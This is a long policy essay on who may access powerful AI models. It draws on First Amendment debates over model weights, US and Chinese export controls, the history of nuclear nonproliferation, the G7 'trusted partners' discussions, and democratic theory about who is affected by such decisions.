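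An article in the legal publication Lawfare argues that language models have a claim to protection as "pure speech" because they are made from human expression and model it. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) reaches the same conclusion on the grounds that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers make editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails. Both points are persuasive against a law that bans model output criticising the president, but they are weaker against a law aimed at a model's ability to break into computers, since that law would apply whatever opinions the model produced.

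Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a chatbot's answers are not well understood as one human's message to another, but accepts that weights and outputs may have some constitutional protection. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still classify a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint, as Patel did with encryption licensing.

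With the question this unsettled, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing law, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The encryption cases and an earlier Supreme Court case about film censorship, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), indicate what those protections would be:

- The law sets a definite standard for refusal, such as a demonstrated ability to carry out attacks that public models cannot.
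- Officials must decide by a short deadline.
- If they want to refuse, they must go to court themselves and prove their case there.
- The court rules promptly.

A serious test of a model may take weeks, so the deadline would have to be longer than it was for film censors, who could watch a film in two hours. The export law that Lutnick used in June has almost none of these protections. Most of them would be worth having even if weights are not speech, because a developer refused permission to publish needs a reason and a hearing either way.

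American courts dislike prior restraints partly because the state can usually punish harmful speech afterwards. Later punishment is a weak alternative for model weights, because a fine does not remove a model from thousands of hard drives. *Responsibility follows control* accepts that blocking a release may sometimes be necessary but says it should be rare. It compares AI to road safety, where car makers, drivers and bars that serve drunk customers face separate rules based on what each controls.

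### Where export controls can still reach

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints, which do not include the files themselves. American export rules generally exclude software and information that anyone can obtain freely. The Biden administration exempted published weights when it imposed controls on the weights of the largest models in January 2025, and the Trump administration dropped the whole rule that May.

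Another Just Security article explains that controls on open models would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded one, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. An American rule also would not bind a Chinese developer, whose model Americans and everyone else could still download.

Controls are more practical where a few parties trade something scarce. A government can restrict the chips that developers need for training, as the United States does with China. It can also require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to check their customers, since few users can run the biggest models on their own machines. Neither measure stops someone with a smaller model and a good computer. Because a frontier model still takes a large organisation and a great deal of money to build, a government can also act before publication,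 while only the developer has the weights. Governments had no such opportunity with encryption, because one capable programmer could write a program like PGP.

### China's draft controls

China's leading developers publish many of their models, so its government has had to decide how an export law should treat publication. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. The commerce ministry's notice, 商务部 (2026), lists 23 of them under AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

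The technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI would be on the prohibited list, and AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would need a licence. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, sets out the thresholds for large models. A licence requirement would apply to the core technology of a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations.
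- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

A developer can check its own parameter count, but its rank changes whenever a competitor releases something better.

The draft does not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max have more than two trillion parameters, but 荣 expects their open versions to be exempt from the controls. The controls would apply to ERNIE 5.0, which is about as large but closed. The ministry told 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that publishing restricted technology in future would require a licence, but that approval would be nearly automatic. Developers would still have to apply, so the state would know about planned releases in advance and officials could use the process to become stricter.

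Under the Chinese rule, foreigners could keep using restricted models through an API, a website or an app without an export licence, but installing such a model on a customer's computers abroad would count as an export. Lutnick's letter in June took the opposite approach to hosted use. The Chinese rule applies when the technology leaves China. The technology stays there when a foreigner only gets answers, so the rule avoids the American dispute about whether an answer is an export.

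The ministry says it wants to keep dangerous tools from attackers and to keep AI under human control. The ban on exporting malware technology fits that aim, but the near-automatic licence for publication fits it badly, at least for tools that find software flaws, since attackers can download those too. The draft looks better suited to keeping valuable technology under Chinese control. 荣 connects the draft to Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to be sold to the American company Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April.

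The public could comment until 15 November. The ministries had not announced a final version by early December, so a temporary rule remained in force, requiring exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance. The controls could become tighter than those in the draft. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that officials had talked with the makers of China's most advanced models about limiting foreign access to them.

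### A licence and an open release under the five questions

Congress authorised the licensing of encryption, and China's Foreign Trade Law authorises its ministries to list restricted technologies, although Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out. Nobody authorises a developer to publish a dangerous model on everyone's behalf. People who download the model agree to its terms only for themselves and cannot accept the risk on behalf of others it could harm, such as a nearby hospital.

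The criteria in China's draft are more precise than those in the encryption rules were, and far more precise than those in Lutnick's letter. A developer releasing a model openly needs criteria for deciding whether the model is safe enough to publish, though not for choosing recipients. A developer that takes the risk seriously would state these criteria before it knows the test results.

American officials told Bernstein that his program was on a list, but did not tell Zimmermann why they had dropped his case. The Chinese commerce ministry has explained its general aims in revising its catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports, and consulted research institutes and the main companies beforehand, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). A developer that publishes weights can easily publish its safety tests and its reasons with them.

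A government can reverse its refusal to allow publication, even if the answer to an appeal takes years, as it did for Bernstein, but no appeal can undo a publication. Anyone contesting a model's release therefore has to do so beforehand, which means the developer must announce the release in advance and let someone else examine the model.

American officials answered to Congress for the encryption rules, and companies that were losing sales got a hearing there sooner than Bernstein did. Courts could hold a developer accountable if the law made it liable for harm it should have foreseen. But victims would struggle to prove which model an attacker had used, because nobody keeps a record of what people do with weights on their own computers.

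## Nuclear technology: from state monopoly to a treaty between unequal states

Unlike encryption software, an atomic bomb takes uranium and an enormous industrial plant, so in the 1940s governments had a realistic chance of controlling who got one. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body own the dangerous parts of the technology. While diplomats debated the idea, Congress made the technology a state monopoly. A later law let the president share it with chosen countries. Since 1970, a treaty joined by nearly every state has governed who may have the bomb. Several proposals for an international AI agency are modeled on that treaty and its inspectors.

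### An international owner

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, appointed five consultants to study how the world could keep atomic energy out of war. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, chaired the group. Its physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their work became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

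In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious plan of letting every country use atomic energy peacefully if it promised not to make bombs and accepted inspections. Much of the process is the same for peaceful and military uses, so an inspector would have to find out what the operator intended. A single plant for separating uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. They would also need to know as much as the engineers they were watching, and few able scientists would want a career in auditing.

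The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations instead. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, operate every plant that could produce bomb material, and do all the research on atomic explosives. Countries and private firms could get licences for safer work, such as running small research reactors or making radioactive materials for medicine. The Authority would own the fuel and lease it to them.

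Ownership would make cheating much easier to detect. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, and nobody has to prove what its owner meant to do with the ore. Barnard and colleagues called the opening of such a mine a "red light". They also wanted to spread the Authority's plants around the world, so that no country could gain a decisive lead by seizing the ones on its own territory.

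The plan would have taken much control away from national governments. A country could not have mined its own uranium or run the plants on its soil. The consultants admitted that they had not settled how to compensate owners, which mines to work first or who should get the electricity. They also left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

### Baruch's punishments and the Soviet veto

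President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority and added punishments. He estimated that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. He therefore wanted punishments that no great power could veto in the Security Council. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls and punishments were in operation.

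Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with states banning the bomb first and discussing enforcement afterwards. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to foreign geologists while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have had the United States give up its bombs in return for a promise that nobody could yet check. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that the veto mattered to Moscow because most members of the United Nations sided with Washington.

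At the end of December the United Nations' atomic commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946). The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped it. The ten votes could not bind the Soviet Union, whose agreement mattered more than that of any other state except the United States.

A fairer offer might have failed too. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and Gromyko was later certain that Stalin would never have given it up. But the Americans did not test this. They considered no concessions on the main proposal, and even Britain, Canada and the Netherlands complained that they were inflexible, according to Time's *Atomic Age*.

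### An American monopoly, and what it did to Britain

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* became US law in August 1946, while the talks were still going on. It gave the government ownership of all fissionable material, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction, and of every plant able to make enough of it for a bomb. Five civilian commissioners, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, decided who could have small amounts for research or medicine. They could not give any to a foreign government, and they could not exchange information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Congress left room for an international authority by providing that any later treaty would override the Act.

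Britain lost the most. Its scientists had joined the American project during the war, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat. In November 1945 Truman signed a memorandum promising "full and effective cooperation", but when Britain asked for help with a reactor to make plutonium, he replied that the phrase covered only basic science. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, records Prime Minister Clement Attlee's complaint that the Americans cooperated readily on uranium supplies, which benefited them, but much less on information, which would have benefited Britain. Under a new arrangement in 1948, the United States got most of the available ore and Britain got exchanges of information in nine limited areas.

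Britain had a stronger claim than any government that Anthropic refused in 2026, because it had helped to make the technology and had a signed promise. But Roosevelt and Churchill had made their agreements in secret and without authorisation from Congress, and few members of Congress knew of them when they passed the Act that broke the promise. Despite the refusal, Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Serious collaboration resumed only in 1958, after further tests had shown how competent the British were, according to a lecture that the British Academy published.

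### Licences at home and agreements abroad

By 1954 the Soviet Union also had the bomb, so the government's monopoly on nuclear technology gave the United States less protection. Eisenhower (1954) gave two main reasons for the new law in *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*: allies needed information to defend themselves, and private companies could help develop nuclear power.

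The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private firms build and run reactors under licence, though the government still owned the fuel. Anyone whose interests a licence might affect could demand a hearing and then go to court. If a case involved secrets, the commission had to provide a parallel procedure that limited ordinary rights as little as possible. Howard Lutnick's order to Anthropic in June 2026 came with no such procedure.

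The president could now share civilian nuclear technology with other countries if they signed an "agreement for cooperation" and guaranteed not to use it for weapons. The United States signed dozens of these agreements, choosing the partners and setting the terms, so a country that wanted a reactor depended on American or Soviet goodwill.

### What the treaty exchanges

France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep any more states from getting the bomb, and they drafted most of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, and all others can join only as non-nuclear-weapon states.

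| | Five nuclear-weapon states (United States, Russia, Britain, France, China) | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| What they give up | Handing nuclear weapons to anyone, or helping non-nuclear states to make them | Making or acquiring nuclear weapons |
| What they must do | Negotiate in good faith towards disarmament | Accept international inspection of all their nuclear material |
| What they gain | Fewer nuclear rivals | Neighbours under the same ban, and help with peaceful nuclear energy |

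A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests in danger.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, checks the non-nuclear members. Its checks, known as safeguards, work much like a bank audit:

1. The state declares all its nuclear material and where it keeps it.
2. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare the results with the state's accounts, and leave seals and cameras behind.
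3. They look for losses large enough to matter. The Agency's thresholds are 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of the explosive form of uranium in highly enriched material.
4. If the accounts do not add up, the Agency's director reports to a board of 35 governments, which can refer the state to the Security Council.

This is close to the plan that Barnard and colleagues rejected, in which nations would run the dangerous plants and inspectors would watch them. Iraq soon proved them partly right. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been secretly working on bomb material, partly at a site they visited regularly. They had been checking only what Iraq declared. In 1997 the Agency introduced an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice, and most members have accepted it. Inspection has also worked better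 than the consultants feared. In 1992 samples from North Korea showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. But the inspectors could not stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

A separate group of governments sets the rules for nuclear exports. In 1974 India, which had refused to join the treaty, exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments and no founding treaty. The members set public lists of sensitive goods and conditions of sale by consensus, and each applies them through its own export law. Since 1992 a buyer outside the five nuclear-weapon states has had to put all its nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards. Most of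 the countries that buy nuclear equipment have no part in setting these rules.

### Binding only those who agree

No company or government in the earlier cases could show that the people it refused had accepted its right to refuse them. The treaty's defenders can, and their argument runs as follows:

1. No state has a natural right to rule another.
2. A state can bind itself by agreement, as a person can by making a promise.
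3. A government may make such agreements on behalf of its people.
4. The non-nuclear members agreed to do without nuclear weapons and to admit inspectors.
5. The treaty's rules and inspectors therefore have an authority over those states that no outsider could have acquired by its own decision.

This is the kind of actual transaction that A. John Simmons looks for, though it is between states rather than between a state and each of its citizens. Some members plainly made a considered choice. Japan, for example, signed the treaty in 1970 and debated it for six years before ratifying it.

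The third step is the easiest to attack, since dictators signed for many countries. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane make this objection to state consent in general. It has less force here now, because some countries have stayed in the treaty after becoming democracies. South Korea joined under a military-backed ruler in 1975, and its elected governments since 1987 have stayed in, though they could have asked to leave.

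#### Two classes of members

India's leaders have called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". Unequal terms alone do not invalidate consent, because people knowingly sign unequal contracts, and Mexico gains if Brazil has no bomb even though France keeps its own. A cut-off date also avoids an argument over which governments are responsible enough to have the weapon. But the date has no moral significance, and it rewards the states that built the weapon early, including two that did so against the wishes of the other three. A better defence is that the inequality was meant to shrink, but that defence depends on the promise to disarm.

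#### The promise to disarm

The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Most of that reduction came from the end of the Cold War and from separate agreements between Washington and Moscow, the last of which expired in February 2026. All five nuclear-weapon states are modernising their arsenals, and China is also expanding its own.

The treaty's members review its progress about every five years and last agreed on a final document in 2010. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without one, the third failure in a row. Its president called the outcome "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the final breakdown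 to wording about Iran that the United States insisted on, and blames all five nuclear-weapon states for the lack of new commitments. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also cites their unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously.

A party to a bargain is normally released if the other does not perform its part. The nuclear-weapon states can answer that they promised only to negotiate in good faith, with no deadline, and that they have at times done so. This is a defensible reading of the text, but it means that the non-nuclear members gave a precise promise, which inspectors check to the kilogram, in return for a vague one that nobody checks. The non-nuclear members gave up their best leverage in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely.

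#### Consent under pressure

Some states did not join the NPT entirely freely. Their position resembled that of David Hume's man who is carried aboard a ship in his sleep, and who does not freely accept the captain's rule merely because he declines to jump into the sea. Hume used the example to mock the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. South Korea ratified the treaty under pressure from the United States, whose troops defended it. Ukraine, which had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its soil when the Soviet Union collapsed, joined in 1994 in return for compensation and for assurances about its borders from the United States, Britain and Russia, which invaded it twenty years later.

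International law treats an agreement as void if one state extracted it by force, but not if it used economic or diplomatic pressure. That is too lenient a test of legitimacy, though a rule against all pressure would invalidate most treaties. A better test is how bad the alternative to signing was and who made it bad. Sweden could have stayed out of the treaty and lived much as before, but Ukraine could not, and one of the states pressing it hardest was Russia, which it had most reason to fear.

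#### The exemption for India

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, after a long American campaign, allowed its members to sell civilian nuclear technology to India. India still had nuclear weapons, had tested more in 1998 and had never joined the treaty. In exchange it agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards and repeated a pledge not to test again.

There were arguments for the exemption. It let inspectors into reactors they could not otherwise have entered, and India had not sold bomb technology to others, as Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist had. But access to nuclear trade was part of what the treaty's non-nuclear members received for giving up the bomb, and India now had both the trade and the bomb. The Group published India's commitments but no general test that another country could try to meet, and it has not given Pakistan a similar exemption. Buchanan and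 Keohane's criticism of the International Monetary Fund applies here too, because more than a hundred states that had kept to the treaty had no vote on the change.

### Nine nuclear powers

About 190 states belong to the treaty. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the five that the treaty recognises, North Korea, and India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined. Israel has not admitted to having any. South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s.

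*No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) credits the treaty with a central role in preventing the spread of the bomb. The size of that role is hard to judge, because states that did not want nuclear weapons had the least reason not to join. Germany and Japan had American protection. Argentina and Brazil gradually ended their rivalry through mutual inspections, and joined the treaty only afterwards. The cost and difficulty of making a bomb discouraged others.

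The treaty gave inspectors a legal right of entry, which no state would readily grant to a rival. It also assured each member that someone was checking its neighbours, which removed a common reason for starting a weapons programme. Because the non-nuclear members had publicly promised not to build a bomb, other states could respond to a breach without first having to argue that building one was wrong. The treaty contributed little to the fall in the number of warheads.

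### What made control possible

Several physical facts helped:

- **A necessary material.** Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without uranium, or plutonium made from it, apart from a route through thorium that needs uranium to start. Rich deposits occur in relatively few places.
- **Large plants.** The wartime separation works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were huge and used enormous amounts of power.
- **Material that inspectors can measure.** They can weigh plutonium, seal it in a container and come back to see whether it is still there. Dust from a plant can reveal what its operators have been making.
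- **Separable uses.** A hospital can treat cancer with radioactive materials that are useless for a nuclear explosion.
- **Time.** Making enough material for a bomb usually takes months or years, which gives other states a chance to react.

These advantages were never complete, and some have shrunk. Barnard and colleagues warned that the size of the Oak Ridge plants was "not a law of nature". Modern centrifuges enrich uranium in far less space and with much less electricity than those plants did, and Iran installed some inside a mountain.

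### The five questions for the treaty and its gatekeepers

The non-nuclear members authorised the inspections by ratifying the treaty, and no other decision-maker so far has had such broad consent. The Nuclear Suppliers Group acts only on its members' own authority. Each member is entitled to control its own exports, but together they set terms for countries that never agreed to them.

The criteria are public, including the 1967 date, the Agency's thresholds in kilograms and the Group's lists of goods. The exemption for India showed that a powerful state can get a criterion waived.

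Inspectors have to give their evidence to the Agency's board, where the accused government can answer it. The Group, by contrast, meets in private and does not have to explain its decision to a country it turns down.

A non-nuclear state can dispute the inspectors' findings before the board, but complaints against the nuclear powers have failed. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, so only those cases went ahead. In 2016 the court dismissed all three without ruling on the disarmament claim. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

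The two classes of state are held to account just as unequally. In June 2025 the Agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The next day Israel, a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty, began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States soon joined in, without Security Council authorisation. By contrast, each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto any Security Council action against itself. Each can also block a finding by the review conferences that it has broken its promise to disarm, because the conferences work by consensus.

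## The G7 'trusted partners' plan and the countries left out

The nuclear treaty sorts states by a public date, and the states it restricts agreed to it. The United States has also tried to decide which countries may have advanced AI, in an export rule in January 2025 and again in talks with its allies in June 2026. Most of the countries left out had no part in the decision.

### Three tiers of countries

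In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a worldwide export rule for AI, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It controlled the advanced chips that developers need to train and run models. It also controlled the weights of the largest closed models, which no American export rule had done before, according to Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*. The rule sorted countries into tiers and treated them accordingly, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

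| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of the largest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies, including Britain, Canada and Australia | Almost no restriction | Only companies based in Tier 1 could store them, in highly secure data centres |
| 2 | Most of the world | A cap for each country | The same as in Tier 1 |
| 3 | Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia | Banned | Banned |

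A Tier 2 country was usually capped at the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027, though its government could double the cap by reaching an agreement with Washington. Tier 1 companies that wanted to build beyond the caps had to keep 75% of their AI computing power in Tier 1 countries. The rule did not stop foreigners from using hosted models, so a bank in Nairobi could have kept using an American chatbot, but Kenya would have found it harder to build its own large data centre. Lutnick's order of June 2026, by contrast, restricted who could use two models but did not restrict chips.

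Tier 2 included India, Brazil and Singapore, as well as Poland and Portugal, although the last two belong to both NATO and the European Union. The European Commission objected that the rule treated some EU members worse than others. Poland's government could look up its tier and cap, while Singapore's government had nothing similar to consult when Anthropic chose the members of Glasswing. But the rule set no test that Poland could meet to move up a tier.

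On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. Officials called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Seven Republican senators had argued that it would push countries towards cheap Chinese substitutes. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" but did not say which ones. The administration then negotiated over chips country by country, beginning that month with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A country's access, which the rule had based on a published list, now depended more on what the country could offer in a negotiation. This favours Gulf states with money and cheap energy over poorer countries such as Malawi.

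### What the leaders agreed at Évian

The G7 leaders met at Évian in France three days after Lutnick barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and Lutnick's order took that access away within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

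At the opening dinner, delegates talked to Lutnick about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites a diplomatic source who said the partners could be countries or companies. If Germany were a partner, Berlin might decide which German hospitals to protect first, whereas Washington would make that choice if the partners were companies. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* reports that France argued that keeping the models from allies was itself dangerous, because governments need such tools to protect their energy, water and health networks.

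On 17 June the G7 leaders had lunch with about a dozen technology executives. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI, and Canada supported it. The US government had just forced Anthropic to switch off its two best models. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international testing forum. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no binding commitments followed.

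The summit did not create the trusted partners scheme. President Emmanuel Macron of France listed the nine statements the leaders had adopted, on subjects from cancer to drug trafficking, and none was about access to AI models (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, 2026). In the statement on economic growth, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the risks and opportunities of frontier AI. Macron said the leaders had also agreed to work on a platform for cooperation "between a number of democracies", which would set common standards and help keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes. Ministers were to finish the work in September. The Danish newspaper B.T. points out in *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) that the G7 has no formal powers, so even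 a detailed agreement would have left Lutnick in control of the licences.

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, so the allies no longer needed an exemption. The EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals and other inputs for AI, while they were still shut out of the models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted only in some cases.

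Work on the platform has moved slowly. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his G7 counterparts about setting up an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). The ministers met online on 20 October and discussed sharing information about dangerous models and the steps developers could take before release. They also considered a high-level group to coordinate the four G7 bodies that already deal with parts of the subject, though 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, stresses that this is only an option. The chair's statement, as that article describes it, covers risks and how to share information about them, but leaves open who may use the models.

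### Britain's testers

Britain had seemed sure to be included in any group of trusted countries. Its AI Security Institute had tested Mythos in April, when no other foreign government had the model. But the Trump administration at some point asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers not to give the institute new models before release, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, the report said. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, so the Telegraph is the only source for this account.

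If it is right, the request is harder to defend than most refusals. The institute wants models in order to test them, and it publishes much of what it finds, so a bank in Lagos can learn from its work as easily as one in London. It can also evaluate a dangerous model safely, which Anthropic had said other applicants might not be able to do. There are good reasons to limit testing abroad, since spies could steal any extra copy or account. But the United States trusts Britain with nuclear secrets, and its officials would need to explain why a few weeks with an unreleased model were different. Chatham House had warned in July that keeping models from foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence that everyone, including the United States, needs in a crisis.

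### Objections from outside the circle

Eduardo Levy Yeyati, an Argentine economist, had complained in April that Anthropic's criteria allowed no appeal. Under a trusted partners scheme, he would have had the same complaint about a group of governments instead of one company. Singapore's Tan Kiat How had told parliament not to count on early access.

Tuhu Nugraha, the head of an Indonesian policy network, makes a fuller objection in Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma*. He argues that restricted access creates two kinds of inequality. Excluded countries have less time to prepare, because others test the models and hear about the dangers first. They also have no say in what counts as harm or how much risk is acceptable, though weak public institutions may make them the first to suffer. Nugraha asks for early warnings, a role in evaluations, and practice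 exercises for banks, power companies and telephone networks, but he does not demand the models themselves. He wants poorer countries to bargain for these things by forming a "Digital Non-Aligned Movement", named after the group of states that joined neither side in the Cold War.

The G7's guest list supports his point about representation. Leaders from Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea sat in on the discussion of AI at Évian. In October the ministers invited the same five countries to the session on protecting children online but not to the one on AI security, 春夏冬 reports. Japan's minister offered to spread the G7's values through a group of about 70 countries and regions that support its voluntary code for AI developers. This is courteous, but it gives countries that will have to live with the rules no part in writing them.

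Macron called the guests "other democracies in partnership". They included India, which has more voters than the whole G7, and Egypt, which few political scientists would count as a democracy. The guests were therefore not chosen simply for being democracies.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, took advantage of this. On the last day of the summit, he invited every country to join a global AI cooperation organisation that Beijing was setting up (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). China could also offer cheap and free models, though its draft export list of October shows that it too means to keep control of its best technology.

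In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) says the Évian summit left open how a framework that excludes China could claim universal legitimacy. The G7 could reply that it never claimed to speak for the world, and a group of states may make rules for its members. But that reply does not address how the members' decisions affect people elsewhere.

### Who should have a say

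Anthropic answers to its investors and customers, and the American government answers to American voters. A woman with savings in a bank in Accra is in none of these groups, but she could lose her savings in a break-in at her bank. The philosopher Robert Goodin's principle would include her.

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Goodin argues that a group cannot decide by vote who belongs to it, because it would first have to know who may vote. Countries have settled the matter by history and territory. Goodin thinks these are acceptable only as rough guides to who should have a say. Under the all-affected principle, people earn a say in a decision by being affected by it, and people who live near one another tend to affect one another's lives.

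The principle is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on which way it goes, and that depends on who takes part. If the G7 lets Ghana into its scheme, Ghana's banks gain a tool and some other country's banks may lose their place. If it keeps Ghana out, different people are worse off. Goodin avoids the circularity by including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which means nearly everyone in the world on nearly every question. He accepts this as the ideal. As a fallback, he suggests limiting what states may do to outsiders, or compensating outsiders for the harm states cause them.

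Robert Nozick had already given the best-known counterexample. A woman's choice among four suitors deeply affects all of them, but they do not get a vote on whom she marries. Being affected by a decision is therefore not enough to give someone a claim to a say in it, at least when the decision is about another person's own life. A company that refuses to sell a chatbot could make the same argument. The argument is less convincing when the company or its government is deciding whose hospitals to defend, because that is much more like a fire brigade's decision than a choice of whom to marry.

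The main rival principle gives a say only to people whom a power commands or coerces. Arash Abizadeh applied it to immigration in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008). He argues that a democratic state must justify its use of force to everyone it uses force against, including foreigners at its borders, so its citizens have no right to decide border policy alone. His conclusion is radical, but his test is much narrower than Goodin's. The fuel Canadians burn may contribute to a drought in Ghana, but this would not give Ghanaians a say under Abizadeh's test, because burning fuel does not command or coerce them.

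David Miller replied that a border usually prevents people from doing one thing without forcing them to do another. Someone Canada turns away can still go somewhere else or stay home. If he is right about borders, the same is true of denying access to an AI model. Anthropic does not threaten the bank in Accra when it turns down the bank's application, and the bank can still look elsewhere. American export law is a closer case because its penalties can reach a foreigner who passes on controlled technology.

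Under the coercion test, a company in a Tier 2 country that wanted more chips would have had a claim to a say in American rules on security and reporting, because it would have had to obey them. A trusted partner that accepted conditions of use would also have a claim. Oddly, a country that the United States left out completely would have no claim, because it would receive no instructions, even though it might be in the most danger. The test explains well what is wrong with ordering people about without consulting them, but it barely addresses the problem of leaving them exposed.

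### A bank in Accra

Suppose a bank in Accra and a bank in New York run the same payment software, and only the New York bank has a restricted model.

1. On the first day, the New York bank's model finds a serious flaw. The bank switches off the faulty feature that afternoon and tells the program's maker.
2. The Accra bank leaves the feature on, because nobody has told it anything. Its program is no weaker than it was the day before, but it stays open to anyone else who finds the flaw.
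3. On the sixtieth day, the maker publishes a repair. Attackers can now compare the old version with the new one and work out what was wrong, and a model that is good at hacking shortens this work.
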